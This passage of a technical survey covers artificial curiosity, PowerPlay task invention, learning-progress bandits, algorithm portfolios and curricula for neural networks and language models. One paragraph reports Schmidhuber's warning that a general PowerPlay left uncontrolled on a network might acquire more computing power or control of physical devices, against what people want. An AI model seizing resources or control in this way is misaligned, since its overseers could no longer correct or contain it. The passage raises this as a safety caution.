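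Information gain, the expected change in an agent's beliefs, also avoids the noise trap, and a 1995 version of the curious agent used it. But an ideal Bayesian agent has every hypothesis in its mixture from the start, and its beliefs change only when it makes a new observation. A compressor with limited computing power may overlook a regularity in stored data and find it later by working longer, without new data. Schmidhuber therefore distinguishes between earning the reward by compressing old data better and earning it by acting to obtain new data that the agent can learn to compress. In principle, one reward could guide how the agent spends both its computation time and its interaction time.

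How much compression progress the digits of π offer depends on the learner. A thousand random digits take about 3,322 bits to store. A learner that predicts each digit from the frequencies of recent ones never does better than this with π, because the digits look random to it. But a short program can calculate them all, and if that program takes 200 bits, a learner that finds it saves more than 3,100 bits at once. An ideal universal agent would already have the program among its hypotheses. About 60 digits would be enough to offset the program's 200-bit length, so the digits would soon become routine for this agent.

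*Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) applies the same idea to music. A listener should avoid both a song they have just heard ten times and one whose rhythm and harmony are so unfamiliar that they can find no pattern in it. People who have studied twelve-tone music tend to enjoy Schönberg's more than people who have not, which would fit the theory if their training helps them hear its structure. But this explanation is easy to give after the fact, and the paper calls for controlled experiments to test whether people's enjoyment peaks when their predictions are improving fastest.

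The basic formula ignores the time the agent spends learning. A system that Schmidhuber built between 1997 and 2002 accounted for it. Either of the system's two modules could propose a small program as an experiment and bet on its result. If the other module predicted a different result, the system ran the program and the winner took the loser's stake. Neither module gained from results that both could predict. Every computation and action lowered the reward per unit of time, so both modules had an incentive to look for surprises that took little time to produce. The system could therefore learn both what to learn and when.

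### Why add curiosity to a universal agent?

*Driven by Compression Progress* accepts that universal agents such as AIXI would learn on their own to be curious wherever it helps, and asks why anyone should then write a separate rule for curiosity.

The argument for built-in curiosity is that universal agents ignore how much computation they need, whereas a real agent can perform only a fixed number of operations per second. In many environments, a real agent also rarely receives any reward. It might need an enormous amount of computation to work out from scratch that understanding the world is useful, and the designer can spare it that computation by building curiosity in.

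Suppose an agent must make 20 correct left-or-right choices in a row to reach a reward, and any wrong turn sends it back to the start. An agent that chooses at random needs about a million attempts on average to reach the reward. Now suppose each correct turn also reveals a new pattern that is easy to learn. A curious agent gets a signal at every step, so it can learn the choices one at a time and needs at most 40 attempts. If the wrong turns reveal the patterns instead, curiosity leads the agent away from the reward.

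*Driven by Compression Progress* states the rule's assumption that, in realistic worlds, a better explanation of the past can only help the agent predict the future and solve its tasks. Schmidhuber reports that curiosity helped agents collect ordinary reward faster in several of his experiments, but adds that someone can always design an environment where curiosity does harm.

The rule therefore does not follow from reward maximisation, because the agent maximises the sum of its curiosity reward and the reward from its environment. Suppose staying in the corridor still earns half a point per action, and opening a red box earns no points but saves 20 bits. If one bit counts as much as one point, an agent with 100 actions left opens 100 boxes and earns no points, when it could have earned 50. It even opens a box on its last action, when it can no longer use what it learns. AIXI would open a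 box only if it expected the contents to earn it more than half a point later.

A designer can reduce this loss by giving each bit less weight. At a hundredth of a point per bit, a box is worth 0.2 points, so the agent stays in the corridor. But it also ignores an equally informative box whose contents would have helped it. The right weight depends on how often knowledge is useful in the agent's world, which the agent does not know at the start.

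The premise that a universal agent would discover curiosity for itself also may not hold, because AIXI with a dogmatic prior may never leave the corridor to find out what exploring would bring. Rewarding compression progress does not fix every such failure. After enough failed pulls on a dead lever, the compressor predicts the next failure almost perfectly, so a curious controller expects no further progress and stops pulling, much as AIXI does. The argument for rewarding compression progress is that it saves computation in worlds where learnable things tend to be useful.

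### How PowerPlay invents tasks

To maximise future compression progress, the agent must predict how well it will learn. *POWERPLAY* (Schmidhuber, 2011) proposes a simpler procedure that looks only for the next thing the agent can learn. It starts with a problem solver, such as a program or a neural network, and a list of tasks the solver has mastered. It then searches for a new task and a change to the solver that together meet three conditions.

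1. The old solver cannot do the new task.
2. The changed solver can do it.
3. The changed solver can still do every task on the list.

When it finds such a pair, PowerPlay adds the task to the list, keeps the changed solver and starts again.

Each task comes with a test of success and limits on the solver's running time and size, so the same goal with tighter limits can be a new task. If the solver takes 500 steps to sort ten numbers, sorting them in 300 counts as a new task. Schmidhuber suggests requiring a minimum improvement, so that the search isn't spent on many tiny gains.

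Checking old skills in the real world could take a lot of interaction time, and the world may have changed since the solver acquired them. PowerPlay therefore stores what the solver observed and did during each successful attempt. To check a skill, it feeds the recorded observations to the changed solver and tests whether the solver produces the same actions. This takes no interaction time, but it rejects a solver that would reach the same goal by a different route. A looser variant estimates the solver's performance by repeating each task a fixed number of times in the real world, assuming that the trials are repeatable.

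### Why the quickest tasks come first

PowerPlay can run the search with OOPS. Each candidate is a program that invents a task, changes the solver and demonstrates that the three conditions hold. As before, a candidate that has probability $P$ and needs $k$ steps succeeds after about $k/P$ steps of search, up to a constant factor, but $k$ now includes the steps for all three jobs. PowerPlay accepts the first candidate to succeed.

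| Candidate | Probability | Steps to invent the task | Steps to change the solver | Steps to check everything | Search steps needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task that alters much-used code | $2^{-10}$ | 50 | 200 | 750 | 1,024,000 |
| Small separate skill | $2^{-12}$ | 20 | 30 | 50 | 409,600 |
| Hard task | $2^{-20}$ | 100 | 5,000 | 400 | about 5.8 billion |

PowerPlay would learn the small separate skill, even though the first candidate is four times as probable, because checking the skill takes so little time. The ranking does not account for a task's usefulness, so PowerPlay would postpone the hard task for as long as quicker ones were available, even if the hard task were the one that mattered.

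Schmidhuber points out that searching for tasks and solvers together can be much shorter than searching for solvers alone, despite the many more combinations, because some simple task with an easy solution is often within reach. The same ranking determines whether PowerPlay learns something new or makes an old skill faster. If speeding up an old solution takes less search than finding a new task, PowerPlay speeds up the old solution first.

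Schmidhuber describes PowerPlay as a greedy version of his theory of curiosity. The first drawback he lists is that it is short-sighted, since many small gains may delay a large one. It also uses a simple yes-or-no test for progress, whereas the original theory measures progress in bits. However, PowerPlay does not have to predict its own future learning, and it cannot lose a skill it has acquired. A second variant relaxes the guarantee against forgetting. It gives each solver a score, where lower is better, based on its size, its running time on all the tasks so far and the rewards for solving them. It accepts any change that lowers the score by a set amount, so the solver may forget a skill if the gains elsewhere are large enough.

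### Experiments with a moving eye

*First Experiments with PowerPlay* (2012) tested the method on a recurrent neural network, which feeds its own activity back into itself and so can remember earlier inputs. The network had 20 groups of four neurons. It received input from a still picture through a *fovea*, a small window that it could move around the picture using eight of its outputs. The invented tasks were new sequences of fovea movements.

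In eight hours on a standard PC, the network invented 67 such sequences before it halted, or about one every seven minutes. It also learned to carry out some of its earlier sequences with less computation. Different skills often shared connections, so the network was reusing parts of what it had learned. Although it had to preserve more and more skills, the time it took to find a new one did not have to grow in proportion.

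The experiment shows that the procedure can run and accumulate skills on modest hardware. But the count of 67 sequences is weak evidence of their value, since PowerPlay itself determined what counted as a new task. Measuring their value would require comparing the trained network with an untrained one on a task that PowerPlay did not generate.

In *One Big Net For Everything*, Schmidhuber (2018) later applied PowerPlay's ideas to the design of a single recurrent network that keeps learning new tasks without forgetting old skills. The network can grow or shrink as it learns.

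### Trivial tasks, useless tasks and repeated checks

PowerPlay could in principle satisfy its conditions forever with trivial tasks. For example, it might learn to print 1 when it sees the first symbol, 2 when it sees the second, and so on, storing each answer in an unused part of its memory. The answers would not interfere with each other, so each new task would be quick to check.

Schmidhuber gives two reasons to expect PowerPlay to generalise instead of learning trivial tasks one by one forever. Memory is finite, so once it is full the solver can learn more only by using the same code for several tasks. He also expects reuse to begin well before then, because a task that needs only a small change to existing code is often easier to find than one that needs entirely new code. Once the solver has a general routine for printing numbers, the next printing task no longer counts as new, because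 the solver can already do it. How soon the solver starts to generalise depends on its design. If each trivial task takes 100 bits, a memory of a million bits has room for 10,000 of them. Because PowerPlay ranks tasks by how quickly it can find them, it may store a great many trivial ones before the memory limit forces it to generalise.

A nontrivial task can still be useless, so Schmidhuber proposes mixing in tasks from outside, which steer the solver towards skills people want and affect which tasks it invents next. Another option is to copy the trained solver and use the copy as the starting point for an outside task, without requiring it to keep its old skills. He concedes that some outside tasks will gain nothing from this, and that the invented skills may even slow the search for a solution. He leaves open under what conditions self-made tasks help, a question the compression rule also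 leaves unanswered.

The third objection is that checking takes a lot of computation. If the solver has learned 1,000 tasks and each takes 1,000 steps, testing one proposed change against all of them takes a million steps. Schmidhuber suggests three ways to avoid this. PowerPlay can look for a proof that the change leaves the old skills intact, as a Gödel machine would. It can freeze old code and only add to it, as OOPS does. Or it can keep a list, for each part of the solver, of the tasks that use that part. If a change affects only five tasks, testing it then takes 5,000 steps instead of a million.

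These savings make the search favour changes that affect few old tasks, so the solver tends to split into separate modules. But an improvement to a routine that all 1,000 tasks use would need 200 times as much testing as a change that affects five. If testing takes up most of the time, the improvement has to be 200 times as probable as the narrower change for the search to find it equally soon. PowerPlay may therefore postpone the changes that would help the most tasks, unless it can prove them safe.

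Schmidhuber also warns against letting a general version of PowerPlay run uncontrolled on a computer network, where it might acquire more computing power or control of physical devices. It would keep changing in ways that are hard to predict, and its curiosity could conflict with what people want.

### Systems that set their own tasks in 2025 and 2026

Recent work on language models has returned to self-made tasks, usually using success rates instead of a search through all programs. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a single model proposes tasks and learns by solving them, without any data from people. The environment checks that each task is valid and supplies the correct answer, and the model earns reward both for solving tasks and for proposing ones it can learn from. The designer sets a fixed coefficient to balance the two rewards. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language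 Models* (2026) describes several related methods, including SSR, in which a model alternates between adding bugs to software and fixing them.

*Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (2026) applies the idea to robots in a simulated environment. Its system, RATS, proposes tasks based on the objects in a scene and a record of its earlier attempts. It favours new tasks with an estimated chance of success of about half, which rules out trivial and impossible ones. It stores successful behaviours in a library and can use them later for tasks that people set.

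A success rate of one half is easier to detect than compression progress because it doesn't require measuring improvement, but it doesn't distinguish tasks a robot can learn from tasks decided by chance. For example, a robot that tries to make a tossed coin land on heads succeeds half the time and never improves. A reward for progress would drop to zero on that task, while a robot that chose tasks by success rate alone would keep trying it. The preference for novelty in RATS gives the robot a reason to move on eventually.

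Self-made tasks are also hard to check when no program can confirm the answer. *SearchMaster* (2026) examines this problem for models that learn to search for information. An earlier method, Search Self-Play, picks an answer from a fixed list and has one copy of the model find evidence and write a question that leads to it. The list therefore limits what the model can ask about. Another method, Dr. Zero, lets the model write questions freely from its own searches and rewards difficult ones, judged by the solver's success rate. *SearchMaster* points out that such questions may only appear to need several steps of searching. Its training therefore includes the evidence for each question and considers both how the solver uses its search tools and how often it succeeds.

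## Schedulers that learn how to divide time

PowerPlay has to invent its own tasks, but often the tasks already exist and the learner only has to decide how much time to give each. A student preparing for several exams has this problem, and so does a computer with several programs that might solve the same puzzle. A scheduler can start with equal shares and adjust them as it measures the results of the time spent.

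### The strategic student

Manuel Lopes and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer introduced the strategic student in 2012. The student wants the highest possible mean score when the study time runs out. Let $f_i(n)$ be the student's score on topic $i$ after $n$ units of study. With $K$ topics and $T$ units of time, the student has to choose the numbers of units $n_1, \ldots, n_K$ that maximise

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} f_i(n_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i=1}^{K} n_i = T.$$

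The *greedy* rule gives each unit to the topic whose score it will raise most. Suppose the student has three units and two topics.

| Units studied | Score on A | Gain from the last unit | Score on B | Gain from the last unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.20 |

The greedy student spends the first unit on A and the other two on B, for a total score of 1.05, the highest possible. Two units on A and one on B give 1.00, three on A give 0.80, and three on B give 0.75.

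The rule is optimal here because each topic has diminishing returns and studying one topic doesn't affect the other. The most the student could gain from three units is the sum of the three largest values in the table, 0.50, 0.30 and 0.25. The student can get all three because gains within a topic only get smaller, so a smaller gain never has to come before a larger one.

With less time, the student may skip some topics altogether. For example, a single unit of time should go entirely to A. With more time, the best topic to study changes as the student learns, so the best schedule doesn't give each topic a fixed percentage of the time. *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (Lopes and Montesano, 2014) describes the result as a progression from simpler topics to more complex ones.

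### Where the greedy rule fails

Now replace B with topic C, which adds nothing to the score until the student has mastered all of it. Its scores after one, two and three units are 0, 0 and 1. The greedy student sees no gain from the first unit of C, so they spend all three units on A and score 0.80. They would have scored 1.00 by spending all three on C.

The loss can be much larger. If each unit of A raised its score by only 0.01, the greedy student would still spend all three units on A and end with 0.03 instead of 1.00.

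Topics can also affect each other. If two topics overlap, studying one leaves less to gain from the other, and the greedy rule may miss the best division of time. But if the gains from study never grow as the student learns more, a form of diminishing returns called *submodularity*, a standard theorem guarantees that the greedy rule achieves at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63 percent, of the best possible score. The guarantee no longer applies if learning one topic increases the gains from another, as when arithmetic makes algebra easier to learn.

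Even where the greedy rule is optimal, the student has to know how much the next unit will bring, and a real learner knows only what the last one brought. In the example with A and B, a student who has tried each topic once has seen gains of 0.50 and 0.30. If the student then chooses the topic that has recently improved fastest, they study A again and reach a total of 1.00 instead of 1.05. Lopes and Montesano point out that the two rules lead to the same choice when learning curves are smooth, because consecutive units then bring nearly the same gain.

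### Estimating progress with a bandit

A learner must keep trying topics to find out which ones it is improving at. This makes the problem a kind of multi-armed bandit, where each topic is a slot machine and the payout is *learning progress*, the recent rate of improvement. Unlike with ordinary slot machines, the learner's choices change the payouts, because studying a topic usually leaves less to gain there.

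Lopes and Oudeyer therefore used variants of EXP4, a bandit algorithm that doesn't assume fixed payouts. It relies on a set of *experts*, which are rules that each recommend a probability for every topic. One expert might favour the topic that improved most over the last five sessions, and another might look back over 50. If expert $i$ has weight $w_i$ and recommends topic $k$ with probability $\xi_i(k)$, the standard version of EXP4 chooses that topic with probability

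$$p(k) = (1-\gamma)\,\frac{\sum_i w_i\,\xi_i(k)}{\sum_i w_i} + \frac{\gamma}{K}.$$

The last term reserves a share $\gamma$ of the time for trying topics at random. After the session, the learner measures the gain $g$ on the chosen topic and multiplies each expert's weight by

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\gamma}{K}\,\xi_i(k)\,\frac{g}{p(k)}\right).$$

Suppose there are two topics, $\gamma$ is 0.2, and the learner gains 0.2 on a topic it chose with probability 0.5. An expert that recommended this topic with certainty gets about 4 percent more weight. If the probability had been 0.1, the same gain would have raised the weight by about 22 percent. Dividing the gain by the probability makes up for how seldom the learner tries topics it is unlikely to choose.

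In the long run, the average gain comes close to what the best expert would have collected from the same sequence of payouts. But a different schedule would have produced different payouts, so the guarantee doesn't show that the learner found the best schedule. It also doesn't measure how much the learner's earlier choices increased later gains.

The random share provides some protection against topics like C. With $\gamma = 0.2$ and two topics, the learner gives each topic at least 10 percent of its sessions. Even if no expert ever recommended C, the learner would complete the third unit of C within about 30 sessions on average, which is too long for a student who has only three sessions.

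### Choosing how to learn

The same scheme can divide time among ways of learning a single topic. Lopes and Montesano suggest choosing among regions of a space, teachers, representations or exploration strategies. In one test by Lopes and Oudeyer, the bandit chose among three strategies while an agent learned the rules of an unknown environment: exploring at random, mostly following its best current plan, or using R-MAX. R-MAX treats every situation as highly rewarding until the agent has visited it a set number of times.

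A fixed number of visits has the same drawback as a fixed share of time. Suppose one tile in a maze always behaves the same way, while another is noisy and takes 100 visits to learn. Requiring 100 visits to each tile wastes about 99 on the predictable one, while requiring fewer leaves the noisy one only partly learned. In another paper from 2012, Lopes, Oudeyer and colleagues replaced the fixed visit count in R-MAX with a measure of learning progress, so the agent can move on when further visits stop improving its predictions and start learning again if the environment changes.

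*Diversity-driven selection of exploration strategies in multi-armed bandits* uses a bandit that instead rewards each exploration strategy for the diversity of effects it produces. In experiments with a simulated robot arm, the bandit distinguished good strategies from poor ones even when they differed little, and it performed about as well as the best fixed mixture. Rewarding diversity is useful when the learner doesn't yet have a score to improve, but it may also favor effects that nobody needs.

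*Intrinsic motivation, curiosity and learning* (Oudeyer, Gottlieb and Lopes, 2016) describes a robot that had to find the topics as well as schedule them. In the *Playground Experiment*, a four-legged robot lay on an infant's play mat with a toy elephant it could bite, a hanging toy it could hit, and a second robot that imitated its sounds. The learner predicted the effects of its movements and divided the possible movements and situations into regions. It usually chose a region where its prediction errors had recently been falling, but sometimes tried others.

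The robot typically began with random movements, then directed various actions at objects, and finally concentrated on the actions that worked with each object. The order varied between runs, even with the same initial settings. The designers had not programmed these stages, but they had supplied a small set of adjustable movements and sensors.

The learning-progress rule can also schedule lessons for people. The tutoring program ZPDES proposes exercises on which a pupil's errors are falling fastest, and occasionally tests others that might bring more progress. Its designers tried it with 400 children at 11 schools, using exercises about handling money for seven- and eight-year-olds. According to Oudeyer and colleagues, children reached higher levels with ZPDES than with a sequence written by an expert teacher, and improved more between tests taken before and after the lessons.

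A teacher gives ZPDES part of the curriculum by grouping the exercises by type and difficulty and specifying which ones should come before others. The program starts with the easiest groups and opens harder ones as the pupil advances. Clément, Sauzéon and colleagues (2024) have since combined the program's selections with pupils' own choices.

### Algorithm portfolios

Some schedulers divide computation time among several programs for the same problem, instead of dividing study time. Gagliolo and Schmidhuber studied *algorithm portfolios* of this kind, which learn from each problem they solve how to divide computation time on the next one.

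Running several solvers at once can be faster than running the best one alone. Suppose solver A takes 10 seconds on half the problems and 1,000 seconds on the rest, but nobody can tell beforehand which are which. Solver B always takes 100 seconds.

| Division of the machine's time | Average time to a solution |
|---|---|
| A only | 505 seconds |
| B only | 100 seconds |
| Half each | 110 seconds |
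| 24 percent for A, 76 percent for B | 87 seconds |
| A alone for 10 seconds, then B alone | 60 seconds |

The last schedule is the fastest because it switches to B if A has not finished after 10 seconds. At that point A will need another 990 seconds, so B is the better choice. Making this switch requires knowing how the solvers' running times are distributed.

Gagliolo and Schmidhuber's method learns these distributions while it works, with no separate training phase. For each solver, a statistical model estimates the chance of finishing within any given time, using earlier problems and features of the current one, such as its size. The method then chooses among ten time allocators. One gives every solver an equal share. The other nine use the estimates to minimise the time by which the portfolio reaches a certain chance of finishing, which ranges from 10 to 90 percent across the nine.

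These goals can lead to opposite choices. In the example, an allocator set to reach a 10 percent chance of success as soon as possible gives all the time to A, which gets there in 10 seconds. One set to reach a 90 percent chance gives all the time to B. Nobody knows in advance which goal produces the lowest total running time, and the first predictions may be poor. A bandit therefore chooses among the allocators, and the time an allocator takes to solve a problem counts as the loss for choosing it.

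Ordinary bandit guarantees require a known upper limit on the loss, but a solver may run for a second or a month. Gagliolo and Schmidhuber's 2008 algorithm starts with a guess and raises it whenever a running time exceeds it. Let $L^*(M)$ be the total time the best single allocator would need for $M$ problems, and let $\mathcal{L}$ be the longest running time. For a fixed set of allocators, and ignoring logarithmic factors, the expected extra time grows at most in proportion to

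$$\sqrt{\mathcal{L}\, L^*(M)}.$$

If the best allocator averages 10 seconds per problem and the longest run takes 1,000 seconds, this expression equals 100 percent of the best allocator's total after 100 problems, 10 percent after 10,000 and 1 percent after a million. The constants in the actual bound make these percentages larger. The portfolio therefore needs a long series of problems before the guarantee becomes useful, especially if some runs are extremely long.

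Gagliolo and Schmidhuber tested the method on 1,899 satisfiability problems, which ask whether some assignment of true and false values makes a logical formula true. They used two solvers. G2-WSAT searches quickly for such an assignment but runs forever if none exists. Satz-Rand is slower when an assignment exists but can also prove that none does.

They compared the total time with that of an imaginary scheduler that runs only the faster solver on each problem. Satz-Rand alone took about 40 percent longer than this ideal. The portfolio with the new bandit took 22 percent longer, and an earlier version based on EXP4 took 14 percent longer. The earlier version mixed the shares proposed by different allocators instead of following one allocator per problem, but it needed an arbitrary limit on running times and so lost the theoretical guarantee that the new bandit has.

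They had also applied the earlier version to auctions in which people bid on combinations of items. The solvers had to find the set of compatible bids with the highest total price.

A portfolio works like Levin search, but with a small set of programs and shares of time that adapt. Levin search runs every program in parallel and fixes each one's share by its length, so a solver described by 100 bits would get one step in $2^{100}$. In a portfolio of two with equal shares, the same solver would get half of all steps. However, a portfolio isn't universal. It doesn't write new solvers, so if none of its solvers can handle a problem, no division of time will help. Its designers therefore make the most important choice when they decide which programs to include.

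### Curricula for neural networks

*Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks* (Graves et al., 2017) applied a similar bandit to training neural networks. Each task was one arm of the bandit. After the network trained on a batch from a task, the bandit received a measure of how much the network had learned. One measure was how much training on the batch reduced the network's error on it. Others estimated how much more complex the network had become.

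In some cases the method halved the time needed to reach satisfactory performance. But choosing tasks uniformly at random also worked surprisingly well. When a network trains on a mixture of tasks, the tasks it is learning fastest already change it the most, so it gets some of the benefit of a curriculum without a scheduler.

Using a separate arm for each task also becomes impractical when there are many tasks. With 25,000 tasks and time for 500,000 attempts, the learner can try each task only 20 times on average. By the time it has enough results to estimate its progress on a task, most of its training is over.

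### MAGELLAN predicts progress on related goals

*MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by using experience with one goal to update the estimates for similar goals. The agent is a small language model, Flan-T5 with 248 million parameters, which learns by acting in a world described in text. A second copy of the model, with its own adjustable parameters, takes a goal as input and predicts the agent's chance of achieving it.

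This predictor trains on the agent's recent successes and failures. Because the model represents similar goals in similar ways, a success at "grow the lion" can also raise the estimate for another carnivore. The system keeps old versions of the predictor, and for each goal $g$ it calculates

$$\mathrm{ALP}(g) = \left|\,C_{t}(g) - C_{t-N}(g)\,\right|,$$

where $C_t(g)$ is the current estimate and $C_{t-N}(g)$ is the estimate from $N$ updates earlier. ALP stands for *absolute learning progress*, which also counts a fall in performance. The agent usually picks goals in proportion to their ALP and otherwise picks one at random. The random share starts at 100 percent and falls to 20 percent.

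Gaven and colleagues tested this in Little-Zoo, a world where the agent can pick up objects, grow plants with water, and feed plants to herbivores and herbivores to carnivores. Many goals are impossible because the scene lacks a necessary object. Of the 25,000 goals in the main experiment, 80 percent were impossible, 16 percent only required grasping something, and 0.1 percent, or 25 goals, involved growing a carnivore. An agent that chose goals uniformly would spend about 400,000 of its 500,000 training episodes on impossible goals and 500 on growing carnivores.

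The MAGELLAN paper compares its method with this uniform choice and with two other methods. One kept a separate record for each goal, and the other kept one for each of five groups defined by experts, including a group that contained all the impossible goals. Only MAGELLAN and the method with expert groups reached at least 90 percent success in every category of achievable goals.

The expert groups led to faster learning. When the method that uses them explores, it picks a group at random and then a goal from that group, so only one exploratory episode in five goes to an impossible goal. When MAGELLAN explores, it picks from all goals, four in five of which are impossible, so even at the end of training it spends at least 16 percent of its episodes on impossible goals.

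Another approach is to regularly pause training and test the agent on every goal. Gaven and colleagues found this impractical, even for a run of 50,000 training episodes. They instead tested the agent on samples from the expert groups and used the results as a reference for measuring the accuracy of the other methods. This took at least 2,048 test episodes for every 1,000 training episodes. MAGELLAN needs no extra episodes, and its estimates were about as close to the reference as those based on expert groups.

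It could also estimate success on goals the agent had never tried. The table shows the average difference between predicted and observed success rates, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Type of new goal | MAGELLAN | Separate record for each goal | Expert groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp an object | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Grow a plant | 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.03 |
| Grow a herbivore | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Grow a carnivore | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.28 |

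The perfect result in the bottom row is misleading. A method with separate records predicts zero for any new goal, which was correct here only because the agent trained with it never learned to grow carnivores.

Gaven and colleagues also tested replacing all the goals partway through training. When the agent was making progress on carnivores, MAGELLAN picked out the new carnivore goals, kept the agent practising them, and did about as well as the method with expert groups. When the agent had stopped improving on anything, MAGELLAN had no progress to guide it, and the agent again found new things to learn sooner with the expert groups.

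The predictor has to adapt its representation of goals to the agent's experience, since results were poor with the underlying language model fixed. Gaven and colleagues caution against extending their findings to open-ended learning in the real world, because they used a small model and a carefully controlled environment.

### Choosing problems for language models

Many language models learn mathematics and programming by attempting each problem several times. The training method compares each attempt's reward with the average for that problem. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, their rewards don't differ, so the model learns nothing from that computation.

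If a model solves a problem half the time, eight attempts have a more than 99 percent chance of including both successes and failures. That chance falls to 57 percent at a success rate of 10 or 90 percent, and to about 8 percent at a success rate of 1 percent. A scheduler can therefore save a great deal of computation by avoiding problems that are much too easy or too hard.

*DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) draws extra problems and discards those on which the model's attempts all succeeded or all failed. On problems from a mathematics competition, adding this step to several other changes raised the score from 42 to 50 percent. The model still has to attempt a problem before the method can reject it.

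*Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses a bandit to choose among categories of problems, such as difficulty levels. The bandit's objective is to maximize the average size of the *advantage*, the difference between an attempt's reward and the average reward for its problem. If rewards are zero or one, this average is largest when the model succeeds half the time. The scheduler can therefore move to harder categories as the model improves, without separately testing its progress.

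Both methods can pick problems whose results depend only on chance, a weakness they share with RATS, the robot system that favours tasks with even odds of success.

### Noise, forgetting and delayed payoff

Measuring progress directly only partly removes this problem, because the measurements are noisy. Suppose a learner compares its success rate over the last 20 attempts with its rate over the previous 20. On a task decided by a coin toss, chance alone makes the two rates differ by about 0.13 on average. If the learner uses absolute progress, it may prefer the coin toss to a task on which it really improves by 0.05.

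Halving the noise in an estimate of learning progress takes four times as many attempts, and by then the learner's ability may have changed. *Active learning and artificial curiosity for fast lifelong learning of sensorimotor skills*, Oudeyer's account of his robotics projects, calls estimating progress highly challenging because progress varies over time and between activities. Combining results from similar tasks, as MAGELLAN does, gives the learner more data without a longer wait. However, if the predictor wrongly treats two goals as similar, it can hide progress on one of them.

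Forgetting undermines the strategic student's assumption that a topic's score stays the same until the student returns to it. Suppose the score on A falls from 0.9 to 0.6 while the student raises B from 0.3 to 0.4. A rule that counts only improvement continues with B. A rule that uses absolute progress returns to A, because A's score changed by 0.3 and B's by only 0.1. But this works only if the decline is detected. A scheduler that updates a topic's score only during practice will keep the old 0.9 for A unless it also uses occasional tests, some random practice, or evidence from related topics.

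A model of memory can predict the decline instead. *Teaching Multiple Concepts to Forgetful Learners* (2018) schedules lessons to maximise a learner's expected performance over the whole session. In one common model, the chance of recalling a fact after a delay $\Delta$ is $2^{-\Delta/h}$, where $h$ is the half-life of the memory. With a half-life of one day, the learner has a 12.5 percent chance of recalling the fact three days later. If a review lengthens the half-life to three days, the chance three days after the review is 50 percent.

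Under the paper's greedy rule, the teacher picks whichever concept would add most to this expected performance. The usual guarantee for greedy rules assumes diminishing returns, so it does not apply here, because reviews can make later reviews more valuable. The paper proves guarantees that depend on measurable properties of the learner and the material. For some memory models, a teacher can calculate these guarantees efficiently before starting.

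A topic like C is harder to deal with, because the student sees no sign of progress until they have finished it. Sometimes the student can get there by learning easier skills first. Oudeyer and colleagues describe a simulated robot that learned to reach for objects, then to grasp a tool, and then to use it. Searching directly for ways to use the tool was far less efficient. In another simulation, a robot learning to speak made no progress at first by imitating others, so it practised its own sounds. Once it could control its voice, it began to make progress by imitating others and switched to that.

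In both cases the early skills brought progress in themselves. Otherwise, a rule based on recent progress would have given no reason to practise them. A teacher can instead specify what has to come first, as in ZPDES. Some systems plan several steps ahead to maximise future progress. Gaven and colleagues mention a 2024 method that predicts future progress with a Bayesian model rather than assuming that recent progress will continue.

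The student could use such a prediction to decide when to risk studying C. Suppose the student knows the scores for A and believes that three units of C will bring a score of 1 with probability $q$, and that otherwise no amount of C will bring any. The first two units reveal nothing, so the student should study C only if $q$ is above 0.8, the score that three units of A are certain to bring. An agent like AIXI compares every possible order of study in this way. With ten topics and 20 units of time, there are $10^{20}$ orders, so practical schedulers usually evaluate only the next unit.

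## Choosing a learning target by its cost in bits

Unlike the strategic student, who picks from a given list of subjects, an agent in an unknown world has no such list, and there is usually far more to learn than it could ever use. In *Deciding What to Learn*, Arumugam and Van Roy (2021) ask how an agent should choose its own *learning target*, the fact about the environment that it tries to learn instead of learning the whole environment. Their agent weighs how much information a target requires against how much reward it loses by learning only that target.

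### When the best action is a poor target

Thompson sampling always aims for the best action under the hypothesis it has drawn, which works badly when there are many actions and little time. Suppose a slot machine has 1,024 arms, each of which pays a fixed amount between 0 and 1, and the agent has 100 pulls. Under almost any hypothesis the agent draws, some untried arm pays more than the best arm it has found, so it tries a new arm nearly every time and earns about 50 points. An agent that settles for the first arm paying at least 0.9 needs about ten tries on average to find one, and earns about 90 points.

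In the 1950s, Herbert Simon described *satisficing*, which means settling for the first option that is good enough. Daniel Russo and Van Roy built this idea into *satisficing Thompson sampling* in 2018. The agent draws a hypothesis as usual, but takes the first arm on its list that is within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the best one.

The designer has to choose $\varepsilon$. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) notes that the level an agent accepts as satisfactory strongly affects how it learns and performs. Arumugam, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load*, write that another target might be just as good and take fewer bits to learn, and that a fixed rule for the target does not use what the agent has learned since it started.

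### Rate and distortion

Arumugam and Van Roy borrow their method from rate-distortion theory, which Claude Shannon developed for compressing data with some loss of detail. A compressed photograph, for example, takes fewer bits but looks less like the original. In their method, the agent compresses its environment into a recommendation about which arm to pull. The *rate* of a target is the number of bits about the environment that the agent needs to learn the target. The *distortion* is the performance the agent loses by following the target instead of taking the best action.

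Write $\mathcal{E}$ for the unknown environment, $\tilde A$ for the target arm and $d$ for the loss. The *rate-distortion function* gives the fewest bits that keep the expected loss at or below $D$:

$$\mathcal{R}(D) = \min_{\tilde A \,:\, \mathbb{E}[d(\tilde A,\, \mathcal{E})] \le D} I(\mathcal{E}; \tilde A).$$

The mutual information $I$ measures how much the target depends on the environment. Pulling an arm at random has a rate of zero, because the agent can do it without knowing anything about the environment.

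Now suppose exactly one of the 1,024 arms is best, and each is equally likely to be it. Identifying it takes $\log_2 1024 = 10$ bits. The arms form eight blocks of 128. The best arm yields 1 point, the other arms in its block yield 0.9, and the rest yield nothing. If 0.9 is good enough, the agent only has to identify the best arm's block, which takes $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits.

| Target | Rate | Average loss per pull |
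|---|---|---|
| The best arm | 10 bits | 0 |
| The first arm in the best arm's block | 3 bits | 0.10 |
| The same arm in every environment | 0 bits | 0.89 |

The three bits that name the block save 0.79 points per pull, and the other seven save only 0.10.

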